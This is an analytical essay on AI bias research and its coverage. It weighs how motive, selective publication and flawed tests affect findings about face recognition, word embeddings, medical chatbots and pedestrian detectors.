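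People with no interest in provoking anger have found gaps too. In 2015, three years before *Gender Shades*, NIST reported that nine gender classifiers did between 1.8% and 12.5% worse on female faces than on male ones. British government tests of police face-matching software have also found gaps. The maker of the hospital score had an obvious reason to want a different answer, but when Obermeyer and colleagues contacted it after finishing their analysis, it repeated the work on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. *I don't Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive* (Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues, 2021), which Google employees co-wrote, found that speech recognition errors harm African American users and make them feel like outsiders.

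This is the best reply to critics who attribute the findings to outrage. It is a weaker defense of the news coverage, because a journalist can put a misleading headline on a real gap.

The last argument is that publicity gets software fixed. The vendors named in *Gender Shades* did improve their products, which fits this argument. The hospital score suggests that contacting a manufacturer privately can also work. Its manufacturer began working on a remedy after a private approach, before the study was published. The company and the researchers tested a version that predicted a mixture of health and cost, which reduced the bias by 84%, though at the time of publication the company had only planned to release an improved product.

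The argument also limits what the people who make it can claim. If publicity led vendors to fix their software, the error rates that drew the publicity no longer describe that software. Campaigners who take credit for the improvement can't keep quoting the old rates as current, a practice that was one of Baker's complaints.

### Real gaps, poor reports

Some people, including bias researchers, accept that AI bias is real but think much of the reporting on it is poor. In *Bias Is a Math Problem, AI Bias Is a Technical Problem* (2025), Ghosh and Wilson reviewed 189 papers on bias from the previous ten years and found that 155 gave no working definition of bias beyond a mathematical or technical one. Gender was covered in 151 papers, but race or ethnicity in only 57. Only 20 papers explained how to apply their findings in a real system.

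Their sample came from four computer science venues and left out the 2018 conference where *Gender Shades* appeared and the general science journals that published the speech and hospital studies. The criticism therefore applies to most of the field but not necessarily to its most famous results. Malvina Nissim and colleagues, who work on language software, similarly accept that the software is biased but think a popular test, which asks programs to complete analogies, is misleading.

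Careless reporting is easy to find even in good work. Koenecke and colleagues and Obermeyer and colleagues both cite *Gender Shades* as evidence about face recognition, and Smith describes it the same way. NIST's scientists complained about this confusion in 2019. In an April 2025 article about the failings of "AI systems today", Smith also quoted the dialect study's figures as results for ChatGPT without mentioning that they came from GPT-3.5, and left out the finding about respect. These lapses don't affect the original measurements, but critics can fairly complain about them.

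The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* (2026) applies the middle view to face recognition. The federation defines bias as more errors on some groups than on the general population. It reports that error rates have roughly halved every two years in some evaluations, but that the software still does worse on women and on black people. By March 2026, it knew of at least nine wrongful arrests, mostly of black people, after false matches in the United States.

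It puts much of the blame on the users. Police arrested Christopher Gatlin for an assault after face recognition matched him to a grainy picture of a hooded, partly hidden face. They had no evidence to back up the match, and he spent 17 months in jail. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to look for shoplifters, mostly in neighbourhoods with disproportionately non-white populations, and relied on bad photographs and poorly trained staff.

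The Federation of American Scientists disputes Baker's claim that the gaps are nearly gone and his remedy of having an investigator confirm each match by eye. It argues that the software is often better than people at comparing faces and makes its mistakes on the hard cases, so an investigator looking at the same two pictures may well make the same mistake. It wants detailed rules on when the police may run a search and what they may do with the result.

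The federation disagrees with bias researchers about where to put the effort. Buolamwini and Gebru asked companies to publish error rates by group and work to close the gaps. The federation supports both, but expects better training data to reduce the gaps without eliminating them, and thinks rules for users would be quicker to introduce. Even equal error rates would not protect everyone. Police jailed one person the federation describes, a white grandmother from Tennessee, for nearly six months over a bank fraud in North Dakota, a state she had never visited, because face recognition had picked her out.

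## What a researcher's or reporter's motive shows about a finding

Critics of bias research often start by saying that the researcher wanted headlines or a political victory. Philosophers call it the genetic fallacy to reject a claim because of where it came from. Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, gives the example of a politician who takes a position on gun control only because a study showed that her constituents wouldn't elect her otherwise. Her reason is poor, but her position could still be right. If she had instead given up campaign money to take it, people might admire her, but she could still be wrong.

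A researcher who formed her view out of anger could still be right. Klement points out that an unreliable way of forming beliefs leaves a belief unproved but doesn't make it false. Even a magic eight-ball, a toy that gives random answers to yes-or-no questions, is right half the time. To show that a belief is probably false, a critic must show that it came from a method that is wrong more often than right, such as believing the opposite of whatever experts say. Few people form beliefs that way. Baker, ITIF and the Security Industry Association don't try to show that angry researchers usually get the direction of a gap wrong.

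Sometimes the origin of a belief is relevant. For example, if someone with good eyesight saw a cat on a mat in daylight from a few feet away, that is an excellent reason to believe her. A researcher's anger is relevant if it affected what she measured or published.

### How selection changes what a finding is worth

Yudkowsky (2007), in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, imagines a clever arguer who wants to sell a box that may contain a diamond. He says only true things, for example that the box has a blue stamp and that boxes with diamonds are more likely to have one. But he leaves out anything that would hurt the sale. A buyer who treats his list as a fair sample of the facts will pay too much.

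Suppose there are 1,000 AI systems and half of them have a performance gap. A sound test detects 80% of real gaps and wrongly reports a gap in 5% of the systems without one. If researchers test every system once and publish every result, they will find 400 of the 500 real gaps and report 25 false ones. A reader who sees one of these 425 findings should be 94% sure the gap is real.

Now suppose a campaign group runs twenty tests on each system, with fresh photographs each time, and publishes only the worst result. If the system has a gap, at least one test is almost certain to find it. If it has no gap, the chance that all twenty tests find nothing is 0.95 to the twentieth power, or about 36%. The group will therefore report a gap in virtually all 500 systems that have one and in about 321 of the 500 that don't. A reader who knows this should be only 61% sure that a reported gap is real, up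 from 50% before the report.

Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, gives the general formula. Let R be the number of real effects for each absent one, β the chance that a test misses a real effect, α the chance of a false finding and n the number of tests. The probability that a finding is real is then:

R(1 − βⁿ) / [R(1 − βⁿ) + 1 − (1 − α)ⁿ]

In the example, R is 1, β is 0.2 and α is 0.05. Ioannidis was writing about separate teams that study the same question, where only the team with a positive result gets attention. All the teams could be honest. The reader needs to know how many results she hasn't seen, and a motive is only a clue to that number.

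If the group publishes all twenty results, most of the problem disappears. Each positive result multiplies the odds of a real gap by 16 (0.80 divided by 0.05), and each null result divides them by 4.75 (0.95 divided by 0.20).

| What the reader sees | Chance that the system has a gap |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% |
| A finding from the only test | 94% |
| A finding that is the worst of twenty | 61% |
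| All twenty results, with 1 finding | almost 0% |
| All twenty results, with 7 findings | 30% |
| All twenty results, with 8 findings | 97% |

The same published finding can be part of a set of results that almost rules out a gap or of one that almost proves it. Real tests would be less conclusive, because researchers often reuse the same photographs and then repeat the same mistakes. But once the results are public, the group's anger isn't part of the calculation.

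A reader often only suspects that a group selected its results. If she thinks it equally likely that the group ran one test or picked the worst of twenty, she should be 72% sure that the gap exists. Her suspicion weakens the evidence considerably, but the gap is still more likely than it was before she read the report. Even if the group had run thousands of tests or invented its results, she would only return to the 50% she started with. A critic who then concludes that the system treats everyone equally makes Klement's mistake.

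A motivated search can count against a claim when it finds too little evidence for it. In a comment on his essay, Yudkowsky says that a listener's confidence should rise while the clever arguer is talking and drop sharply when he stops, because the listener then knows that the arguer has nothing to add. If a campaign group with money and full access to a system can produce only one doubtful example, that is some evidence that the system works well.

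It also matters what the group selected from. Suppose it tests twenty different systems once each and names one that failed. The chance that this system really has a gap is still 94%, because hiding the results for the other nineteen doesn't change its own test. The reader will go wrong only if she takes it as typical of AI systems in general. (The size of the worst result is another matter, and needs a statistical correction.)

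Motives can also affect a single study, for instance if a researcher drops awkward cases or changes a definition after seeing the data. Ioannidis includes this in a second formula. If one in ten of the analyses that would otherwise have found nothing are reported as findings, the 94% in the example falls to 85%. He says financial interests make such distortion more likely, and so does a scientist's commitment to a theory or to her own earlier results.

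Goodman and Greenland (2007) dispute the claim in Ioannidis's title. In *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False: Problems in the Analysis*, they call his proof partly circular because his model assumes that studies can provide only weak evidence. They agree that there are more false claims than many people suspect.

When nobody can recover the missing results, someone can run the test again. Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007), in *Most Published Research Findings Are False—But a Little Replication Goes a Long Way*, show that a finding is more likely to be true once it has been replicated. They also report that only six of 166 reported links between genes and common diseases replicated consistently, though researchers had studied each link at least three times. In the example, suppose a second team tests the system once and promises to publish whatever it finds. The reader's estimate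 rises from 61% to 96% if the team finds a gap and drops to 25% if it doesn't.

### Vendors, police forces and think tanks

A company that sells AI has the opposite motive from a campaign group, but the same arithmetic applies. If a vendor runs one test and publishes the result whatever it is, a report of no gap should make a reader 83% sure that the system has none. If the vendor runs twenty tests and publishes only the best, it can show a clean result for 494 of the 500 systems that have a gap, so the reader should stay at 50%. With these numbers, a hand-picked clean result is even weaker evidence than a hand-picked alarming one, because the test misses real gaps more often than it reports false ones. This is a good reason to worry about the federal purchasing rules that rely on vendors' own bias tests.

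Ioannidis calls it "reverse bias" when a conflict of interest buries a real finding. He thinks it is less common than bias that produces false findings, though he admits there is no good large-scale evidence. He was writing mainly about medical research, where scientists build careers on positive results, whereas a company testing its own product for bias has little reason to want to find any.

A police force that tests face-matching software several times and announces only the trial in which it worked equally well for all groups should persuade nobody. The force could fix this by listing its trials before they start and publishing all the results. Think tanks usually choose among other people's results. When ITIF wrote about the 2019 NIST data, it looked mainly at the best algorithms, but it said so and the full data were public, so readers could check what it had left out. A think tank's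 funders matter if they can influence which reports it publishes, and in that case readers need to know about the unpublished ones too.

By the same standard, ITIF had a fair complaint when the ACLU did not release the data from its test of Amazon's software.

A recent study shows how disclosure can answer suspicion about motive. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests to five language models about job applicants, borrowers and emergency patients, changing only the name on otherwise identical applications. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a statistically significant difference after correction for the number of comparisons. Vohra works at Amazon Web Services, though the paper says the research is unrelated to that job. Google provided credits for the requests to its own model. A campaigner could dismiss the result as favorable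 to the industry.

But Vohra and Ravikiran fixed their main test before collecting any data, reported all 36 comparisons and released the models' raw responses. They also checked their method by planting artificial disparities in the data, and it reliably detected the larger ones but not the smallest. They admit that their rankings of borrowers and patients could have missed a disparity as large as one found in an earlier study. This openness matters because, as *FairFund-Bench* (2026) notes, earlier audits had reached contradictory results even for the same models. Anyone who wanted a headline on either side could have found one.

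### Domingos's claim that algorithms cannot be racist

Some critics focus instead on the software, arguing that it cannot be biased because it has no motives. In The Spectator's *We must stop militant liberals from politicizing artificial intelligence* (2020), the computer scientist Pedro Domingos wrote that machine-learning algorithms "can't be racist or sexist any more than" the formula y = ax + b can. He argued that they are complex formulas that know nothing about race or sex. He accepted that data and data scientists can be biased, but in his view "debiasing" an algorithm means adding a bias towards some group, which makes it worse at its job. For example, a credit-card company might turn down more qualified applicants to accept equal numbers of men and women.

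Domingos also accused his opponents of wanting political control. They had insulted and threatened him after he questioned the new ethics rules at a leading AI conference, and a research director at a company had published a list of people to "cancel" because they had followed him or liked one of his tweets. Neither side's conduct helps to decide whether an algorithm can be biased.

He ends with a genetic argument of his own, judging a claim by who makes it. He doubts that people are as racist and sexist as progressives claim, because progressives also attribute prejudice to algorithms, which he thinks obviously have none. If progressives are wrong about algorithms, that is a reason to check their claims about people, but it doesn't show that those claims are false.

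In *The Technology of Outrage*, Bridewell, Bello and Bringsjord (2024) respond to the claim that algorithms, being formulas, cannot be biased. They combine it with another common belief in AI research, that people are themselves algorithms. Domingos has said something close to this, that human brains run a single master algorithm for learning. If both beliefs were true, people could not be biased, which is absurd.

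Bridewell and colleagues trace the trouble to the word "bias". In machine learning it can refer to unrepresentative data, to data that accurately record an unfair society, or to inductive bias, which is an assumption built into a method. For example, a program that can only draw straight lines will get a curve wrong, however much data it has.

Bridewell and colleagues suggest that a general learning algorithm has no social bias before it receives data, which is a narrower claim than Domingos's. This may well be true, but no hospital or police force uses software in that state. In Domingos's formula, the training data determine a and b. Once a and b are set, the formula's errors can be larger for one group than for another.

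*Fuck the Algorithm* also notes that "algorithm" can mean a piece of mathematics or a whole system for making decisions. Even a simple rule can treat people unequally. In 2020 school boards in the Toronto area assigned pupils to online classes in alphabetical order, and then could not hire teachers fast enough. Children whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, waited two extra weeks for lessons. This did not require anyone to be prejudiced, and better data would not have prevented it. Programmers' good intentions may affect how much blame they deserve, but are poor evidence of how a system treats people.

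Bias researchers make the confusion worse when they leave the word undefined, as Ghosh and Wilson found that most of them do.

### Three kinds of outrage

Bridewell and colleagues also try to explain why discussions of AI bias become so heated. They suspect that people get angry because AI systems are doing jobs that call for a moral agent, such as sentencing criminals or choosing whom to interview. They divide the anger into three kinds.

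Intellectual outrage is a reaction to treating a program as a person. On this view, a system can be biased in the way a person is only if it considers alternatives, judges them against its values, chooses one on that basis and deliberately acts on it. Current systems cannot do all of this, so people who know how the software works feel an urge to correct anyone who calls it biased.

Moral outrage comes from handing a serious decision to a machine that has no conscience. If the decision is bad, the people who run the machine can avoid guilt by blaming it.

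Political outrage belongs to the people who have to live with a decision. If a computer turns down a loan application and the loan officer says he can't change the decision, the applicant has nobody to appeal to.

This diagnosis is a conjecture, as Bridewell and colleagues acknowledge. They did not survey anybody or run an experiment, and they chose not to name the heated exchanges they had in mind. The diagnosis is plausible, but it cannot show that outrage produced any particular finding about bias.

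Even if Bridewell and colleagues' account of intellectual outrage were true, it would not do much to support the charge that outrage drives reports of AI bias. They describe this outrage as mostly affecting people who deny that algorithms are biased, so critics of the reports would be angry too. An applicant can be furious that she has nobody to appeal to and still be right that the software makes more mistakes about people like her. Bridewell and colleagues accept that some cases of biased output are well documented, and they want more audits. Their most useful suggestion is to keep "bias" as a technical term and use "prejudice" for people.

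### Who gets angry, and who clicks

In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, psychologists Bigman, Wilson and colleagues told participants about a technology company that hired almost no women because the first stage of screening gave them low ratings. Some participants read that an algorithm did the screening, and others that a human personnel specialist did. On a scale from 0 to 100, average outrage was 61.1 when the algorithm discriminated and 73.4 when the human did. The difference seemed to arise because participants thought the algorithm was less prejudiced than the human.

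The Charles Koch Foundation and the US National Science Foundation funded the work by Bigman and colleagues. The first sample of 240 people did not show a statistically significant difference, so the researchers enlarged it to about 800. Adding people after a nonsignificant result makes a false finding more likely, but they reported the change and found the same pattern in five further studies.

The company did not clearly benefit from using an algorithm. In another experiment, Bigman and colleagues measured outrage at the company before and after participants learned of the discrimination. Before, outrage averaged 23.6 if the company used an algorithm and 11.4 if it used a person. Afterwards, the averages were 64.5 and 60.2, a difference that could be due to chance. The greater initial outrage over the algorithm fits Bridewell and colleagues' suspicion that people resent machines making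 human decisions. The milder reaction to the algorithm's discrimination in the first experiment fits it less well.

Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson (2022) reported a contrary result in *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans*, a conference poster about four studies with 1,252 participants. Participants thought an algorithm was more motivated by sexism than a human who did the same thing. Bigman worked on both projects. There is more evidence for weaker outrage, but how people judge an algorithm's motives may depend on details of the story.

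If people feel less outrage at algorithms than at other people, a story about a prejudiced person will anger them more than an unequal error rate. Bigman and colleagues found that participants were more outraged by a discriminating algorithm when its creators were male programmers at a company known for sexism. A campaigner or journalist therefore has a reason to turn a measured gap into a story about bigots. Critics are right to watch for that step, but the gap may still be real.

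News sites have a related incentive. Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023), in *Negativity drives online news consumption*, analyzed experiments from 2013 to 2015 in which the website Upworthy showed visitors different headlines for the same story. In a headline of average length, each additional negative word raised the click rate by 2.3%. The average click rate was 1.39%, so each word added about three clicks for every 10,000 times the site showed the headline. The effect is small, but editors who choose among many headlines every day could still learn to prefer negative ones.

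The results for anger were less clear. Words associated with anger had no significant effect on clicks, and moral language reduced them. In a more exploratory analysis, Robertson and colleagues found that language combining emotions into "outrage" was associated with more clicks. They note that earlier researchers had linked anger to sharing, which people do publicly and partly to show which side they are on. If the same holds for stories about AI, editors would gain most from making a finding sound bad, while the angriest versions would spread through readers who share them.

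*Negativity and Identity Language Have Additive Effects on Online News Consumption* (Rasmussen, Rathje and colleagues, 2025) analysed 43,932 headlines and found that negative words and words about group identity each add to a headline's appeal. A headline about a performance gap naturally contains both. "Software fails black women" is likely to attract more readers than "Software works equally well for everyone", even if the two studies are equally good. Critics of bias research have the same incentive, and The Spectator's headline about "militant liberals" also combines a negative word with a group.

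An editor who chooses stories for clicks will cover studies that find a gap and ignore many that don't. So even if researchers published every result, someone who knows the subject only from headlines would be like a reader shown only the worst result from twenty tests.

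## Whether the test measured what the report says

Critics have found real faults in the tests behind several of the best-known reports of AI bias, though a fault in one part of a study often doesn't invalidate the rest.

### Word analogies

Before chatbots, many language programs stored each word as a list of numbers, called a word embedding. The programs learned these numbers from a large collection of text, and words that appeared in similar contexts ended up with similar lists. Researchers measure the similarity of two words x and y with the cosine cos(x, y), which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when the words are barely related.

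Embeddings can complete analogies. For "man is to king as woman is to X", the program takes the numbers for "king", subtracts those for "man", adds those for "woman" and looks for the closest word, which should be "queen". If a, b and c are the three words in the question, here "man", "king" and "woman", the program picks the word d with the highest value of:

cos(d, c) − cos(d, a) + cos(d, b)

In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) used analogies to expose stereotypes. The analogy in their title became famous, as did "man is to doctor as woman is to nurse". They also asked crowd workers which analogies were stereotypes, and their instructions gave the doctor and nurse pair as an example of a stereotype.

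Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, pointed out that the usual code does not allow the program to answer with a word from the question. This rule is harmless for kings and queens. But an unprejudiced program should complete "man is to doctor as woman is to X" with "doctor", and the code forbids it. Nissim and colleagues removed the rule and ran the famous examples again:

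| Question | Answer with the usual code | Answer with repeats allowed |
|---|---|---|
| man is to doctor as woman is to X | gynecologist | doctor |
| he is to doctor as she is to X | nurse | doctor |
| man is to computer programmer as woman is to X | homemaker | computer programmer |

"Homemaker" fell to second place, behind "computer programmer". Even with the usual code, the program answered "nurse" only for "he" and "she". For "man" and "woman" it chose "gynecologist", which may reflect the sex of the patients more than that of the doctors. When Nissim and colleagues replaced "woman" with "dog", the program answered "veterinarian".

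The new answers don't show that the embedding is unbiased, because the formula is a poor test of bias with or without the rule against repeats. A word's cosine with itself is 1, so "doctor" starts with a large advantage when repeats are allowed. In an invented example, "doctor" has a cosine of 0.30 with "woman" and 0.35 with "man", while "nurse" has 0.45 with "woman", 0.25 with "man" and 0.60 with "doctor". "Doctor" then scores 0.95 and "nurse" 0.80, so the program returns "doctor" even though this embedding associates nurses with women. With repeats allowed, the program also completes "man is to king as woman is to" with "king", and its accuracy on a standard set of analogies with known answers drops from 74% to 21%.

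Bolukbasi and colleagues also devised their own formula, which starts from only two words, such as "man" and "woman", and searches for other pairs that differ in the same direction. Nissim and colleagues agree that this leaves less room for the prejudices of whoever asks the question. But the formula can hardly ever pair a word with itself. And when Nissim and colleagues changed how similar the paired words had to be and how many words the program could choose from, the partner for "doctor" varied between "nurse", "midwife", "gynecologist", "doctors" and "woman". Bolukbasi and colleagues had limited the program to the 50,000 most common words. "Computer programmer" ranks 57,255th, so the example in their title came from the older formula.

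People can also choose which answers to report. In 2019 Thomas Manzini and colleagues published a paper titled *Black is to Criminal as Caucasian is to Police*. They had accidentally asked the question the wrong way round, and had actually found "caucasian is to criminal as black is to police". They corrected the mistake and published new examples, including "christian is to familial as muslim is to warzone". But when Nissim and colleagues tried to reproduce that one with the standard formula, "warzone" ranked 7,172nd on average among the answers. The president of the field's main professional association had used examples from the paper in his or her opening speech at the association's 2019 conference.

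Nissim and colleagues still insist that embeddings contain human biases. They cite studies that measured the bias in other ways, including one from 2017 that compared the gender associations of job titles with the numbers of men and women who do those jobs. In 2019 they wrote that analogies were "probably not the right tool" for finding bias. In the 2020 journal version they dropped the "probably" and kept the statement that the biases are real. So a critic can fairly dismiss the homemaker analogy as evidence but can't cite this work to show that the software was neutral. Neither the analogies nor the better tests measure a performance gap, because they test what a program associates with women, not how often it makes mistakes about them.

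### Race and medicine in chatbots

The chatbot study behind Axios's headline about "racist health info" required more judgement, because doctors had to decide which answers were wrong. Omiye and colleagues based their nine questions on discredited medical formulas and on false beliefs that an earlier study had found among medical students. Between May and August 2023 they asked ChatGPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude each question five times, clearing the conversation after each run. Two physicians read all 45 answers from each chatbot and marked those that contained debunked claims about race, and a third settled disagreements.

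The results varied by topic:

| Topic | What the chatbots answered |
|---|---|
| Genetic basis of race | Almost entirely appropriate |
| Brain size | All correctly said there is no difference |
| Pain threshold | GPT-4 was right every time, but some of Claude's answers claimed a biological difference |
| Skin thickness | All claimed a difference between black and white skin |
| Kidney function | Some answers used race, even when the question did not mention it |
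| Lung capacity | Answers used race when the question mentioned it, and never otherwise |

The Foundation for American Innovation called the study a "fishing expedition" and focused on the question about skin thickness. Omiye and colleagues had said that thickness does not differ by race, citing only a 2000 study that compared white and black women. The foundation's blog post cited three later papers. Its author also asked GPT-4 and got the answer that some studies suggest a difference, that the findings conflict, and that people within a group often vary more than the groups do. The author thought this answer was reasonable and assumed that Omiye and colleagues would have marked it as debunked science.

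This is a good objection, but the three papers support it unevenly. A 2022 review found that the outer layer of skin is thinner in white people than in African and Asian people on most parts of the body. The 2019 paper was about how well skin works as a barrier. The 2009 paper found no significant difference in the thickness of the outer layer or of the top of the layer beneath, which agrees with Omiye and colleagues. The review alone shows that "none exists" was too confident, and that a chatbot should not lose marks for saying that researchers disagree.

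The post says much less about the other topics. On kidneys, it cites a 2020 paper which warned that removing race from the usual formula would make black patients' kidneys look worse than they are. But in 2021 a task force of two American kidney organisations recommended a formula without race, and the chatbots were tested in 2023. Some answers from ChatGPT-3.5 and GPT-4 justified the old formula with a false claim about black people's muscle mass, and the post does not defend that claim. It doesn't discuss lung capacity or pain. One GPT-4 answer gave normal lung function as 10–15% lower in black people, and Omiye and colleagues cite a 2023 statement by the American Thoracic Society against using race that way.

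The foundation also complained that the questions seemed designed to produce bad answers. This is true of the lung questions, where the problem disappeared when the researchers left race out, but not of the plainest kidney question, "How do I calculate eGFR?" A doctor or patient might well type that question, and it got race-based answers even though it doesn't mention race.

The objection therefore removes one of the four topics on which chatbots did badly. The study's title is still accurate, since the chatbots did propagate race-based medicine. Omiye and colleagues counted any harmful answer as notable, as people do when they test a system for weaknesses, so their results show that such answers occurred but are a poor guide to how common they were. The companies have also long since replaced the chatbots tested. *Same child, different risk*, a more recent paper on childhood obesity, still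 uses the present tense when it cites the study as part of a growing body of evidence that leading chatbots reproduce bias.

### The American Civil Liberties Union and Congress

In 2018 the ACLU tested Rekognition, Amazon's face-matching software, on the 535 members of Congress. It used the software to compare each member's official photograph with a database of 25,000 arrest photographs, and the software wrongly matched 28 members to people who had been arrested. The ACLU reported that 11 of the 28 were people of colour, who made up 20% of Congress. So the software wrongly matched about 10% of the members of colour and 4% of the others, though 28 is a small number of matches from which to draw a conclusion about race.

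The ACLU left the software at its default threshold, a similarity score of 80%. Amazon replied that it recommended 99% for police work, and ran its own test at that setting with 850,000 photographs. It reported no false matches for members of Congress. This is a strong result for a database that large, and it suggests that most or all of the ACLU's 28 matches depended on the low threshold. But Amazon was testing its own product, and a police force would also need to know how many true matches the software misses at 99%.

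The Security Industry Association also objects to the database. As far as anyone knows, it contained no photographs of the members of Congress, so any match was bound to be false. Researchers normally measure false positives this way, though the association presents it as a flaw. However, the test couldn't measure misses, so nobody can calculate an overall accuracy from it.

The association has a stronger complaint, which is that the ACLU did not publish the scores of the false matches. With those scores, anyone could have counted how many of the 28 were at 99% or above and settled the argument about thresholds.

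ITIF's *ACLU Claims About Facial Recognition Are Misleading* responds to a second ACLU test, which used photographs of California legislators. ITIF calls the 80% threshold "artificially low" and says the ACLU was still refusing to share its data. It also rejects the ACLU's defence that Amazon had been unclear about the right threshold, because Amazon had repeatedly recommended high thresholds "in the past year", that is, after the first test. Those recommendations make it hard to excuse a second test at the same setting, but they don't show that the guidance was clear in 2018, when Amazon shipped the software with 80% as the default.

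The ACLU's better defence is that police set up the software themselves and need not follow the manufacturer's advice. Writing for the ACLU in *When it Comes to Facial Recognition, There is No Such Thing*, Gerchick and Cagle (2024) say that police typically ask for a list of possible matches, sometimes hundreds of them, so Amazon's 99% threshold might never apply. They also point out that an algorithm can score well on one measure and still show a gap on another. In NIST's tests, an algorithm by the Japanese company NEC found the right person in more than 98% of searches, yet in some tests its false positive rate for black men was more than three times the rate for white men.

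This defence weakens the ACLU's test as well as Amazon's, since the figure of 28 false matches doesn't apply to a search that uses no threshold. Gerchick and Cagle argue that no laboratory test can reproduce the way police use face recognition, with their own databases and poor pictures from surveillance cameras. The ACLU's test, which compared official portraits with arrest photographs, can't do so either. Yet Gerchick and Cagle repeat its figure without mentioning the test's threshold.

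The ACLU showed that a customer who used Rekognition at its default threshold would have got a false match for about one stranger in 19. That was worth knowing, and Amazon could have prevented those false matches by choosing a safer default. The test did not show how often police officers who followed Amazon's advice would get a false match. It was also too small, and the ACLU disclosed too little about it, to establish a racial gap.

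### Facial analysis reported as facial recognition

The ACLU tested software that matches faces, but *Gender Shades* tested software that classifies faces by gender. Its figure of nearly 35% is the rate at which IBM's program mistook dark-skinned women for men. According to the Security Industry Association, people often cite the figure as the rate at which facial recognition misidentifies these women.

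The article that Biometric Update criticised shows how confusion between emotion-reading software and facial recognition spreads. Lauren Rhue, a researcher at the University of Maryland, had tested how three companies' programs read emotions in faces. The Baltimore Sun reported this as an audit of facial recognition, using the term six times, and compared it with the use of face matching at the Port of Baltimore, which does not involve reading emotions. The magazine Government Technology then reprinted the article for public officials, some of whom buy such systems. Nothing in Rhue's quoted remarks was wrong. She had asked whether anyone needs to analyse faces in this way, which is a good question about emotion-reading but has little to do with passport checks.

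Biometric Update says that Buolamwini was likewise clear about what she had tested, and that her broader observations about bias have generally proved accurate. NIST later found large gaps in facial recognition. But readers who believed in those gaps because of *Gender Shades* were right by luck and would have expected the wrong kind of error.

Critics can be just as careless about what a figure measures. The Security Industry Association's page correcting these mistakes repeatedly says that the best algorithms are more than 99% accurate at a "false negative" rate of one in a million. This is impossible, because an accuracy of 99.94% here means that the software misses 6 true pairs in 10,000, and those misses are the false negatives. A bracketed note further down correctly applies the one-in-a-million rate to false positives.

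### Pedestrians and driverless cars

Reports that driverless cars are more likely to hit dark-skinned people also come from tests of different software. Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019), in *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*, tested eight versions of two detectors, Faster R-CNN and Mask R-CNN, which draw a box around each person they find in a photograph. The researchers described these detectors as building blocks of "research-grade pedestrian detection" and had no access to a carmaker's system.

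Wilson and colleagues used street scenes from four places in New York and California and divided the pedestrians into lighter-skinned and darker-skinned. They compared each detector's boxes with ones that a person had drawn, and counted a success if the area two boxes shared, divided by the total area they covered, was above a set level. They then scored each detector out of 100 for average precision, which rewards finding people and penalises false alarms.

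| Overlap required | Lighter-skinned pedestrians | Darker-skinned pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 92.0 | 91.4 |
| 75% | 67.1 | 55.9 |
| Average of ten levels from 50% to 95% | 59.2 | 54.6 |

At the looser standard there was almost no gap. The detectors usually found the darker-skinned pedestrians but placed the boxes less precisely. That could matter for a car that has to locate people exactly, but it is not the same as failing to detect them. The gap at 75% remained when the researchers left out partly hidden people, so crowded scenes don't explain it. At night the detector they tested did better on darker-skinned pedestrians, but there were only 15 of them.

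Wilson and colleagues were frank about how little data they had. Their main comparison included just 100 darker-skinned pedestrians, and they calculated that they would need about 4,000 to confirm a five-point gap. They were less careful in their introduction, which says the detectors did "uniformly" worse on darker skin, but at the 50% standard, two of the eight versions did slightly better on it.

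The university's publicity went further. Georgia Tech's *Research Reveals Possibly Fatal Consequences of Algorithmic Bias* says that the models were nearly 5% less likely to detect darker-skinned pedestrians. This seems to be the 4.6-point difference in the bottom row of the table, where the score mixes finding people with placing boxes precisely. The article acknowledges the criticism that the researchers could not test the models or data the industry uses, but The Washington Times (2019) still began its report "Systems used by self-driving cars to avoid pedestrians".

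Hoffman later co-wrote *ICON²* (2023), which says that this kind of research had no consistent way to separate the effect of skin tone from other differences between the pictures. For example, if darker-skinned pedestrians happen to be further from the camera, a detector may do worse on them because they look smaller.

*Unveiling the Blind Spots* (Li, Sarro and colleagues, 2023), a broader study from King's College London, tested eight detectors on 8,311 photographs from four collections. Four of the detectors find all sorts of objects and four specialise in pedestrians. All eight were research models that anyone could download, and again none was a carmaker's system. The researchers measured the share of people each detector missed, using the 50% standard.

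In August 2023 the university published the results in a press release, King's College London's *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker-skinned pedestrians say scientists* (2023). It said that the detectors were almost 20% more accurate for adults than for children and just over 7.5% more accurate for light skin than for dark. These are differences in percentage points, and the one for skin tone is an average of very unequal results:

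| Detector | Light-skinned people missed | Dark-skinned people missed |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOX | 8.1% | 38.8% |
| RetinaNet | 10.8% | 38.8% |
| Faster R-CNN | 6.7% | 4.3% |
| Cascade R-CNN | 6.4% | 3.7% |
| ALFNet | 42.6% | 44.0% |
| CSP | 61.4% | 64.8% |
| MGAN | 52.9% | 54.9% |
| PRNet | 59.7% | 59.4% |

YOLOX and RetinaNet produced nearly the whole gap. The other six had an average gap of about 0.2 points, and three of them did better on dark skin. The press release attributed the gap to training photographs that show too few dark-skinned people. This can't be the full explanation, because RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN came from the same software toolkit and were probably trained on the same photographs, yet RetinaNet did worse on dark skin and Faster R-CNN did better.

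Li and colleagues then revised the paper, and the gap for skin tone shrank from 7.52 points to 0.44. If the other six detectors' results stayed the same, the gaps for YOLOX and RetinaNet must have fallen from around 30 points to about one. The revised introduction says that the detectors perform similarly for dark and light skin, but it still lists skin tone among the significant biases. The researchers presented the journal version, *Bias behind the Wheel*, at a software engineering conference in June 2025. Its summary reports a gap for age and none for skin tone.

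The headline's claim about children was right for the software tested, though its claim about skin tone did not hold up. The gap between children and adults was 19.67 points in the first version and 20.14 in the revised one. In the first version, every detector missed more children than adults, and the difference was statistically significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and photograph collection. Li and colleagues suggest that this is because children are smaller and detectors have trouble with small objects.

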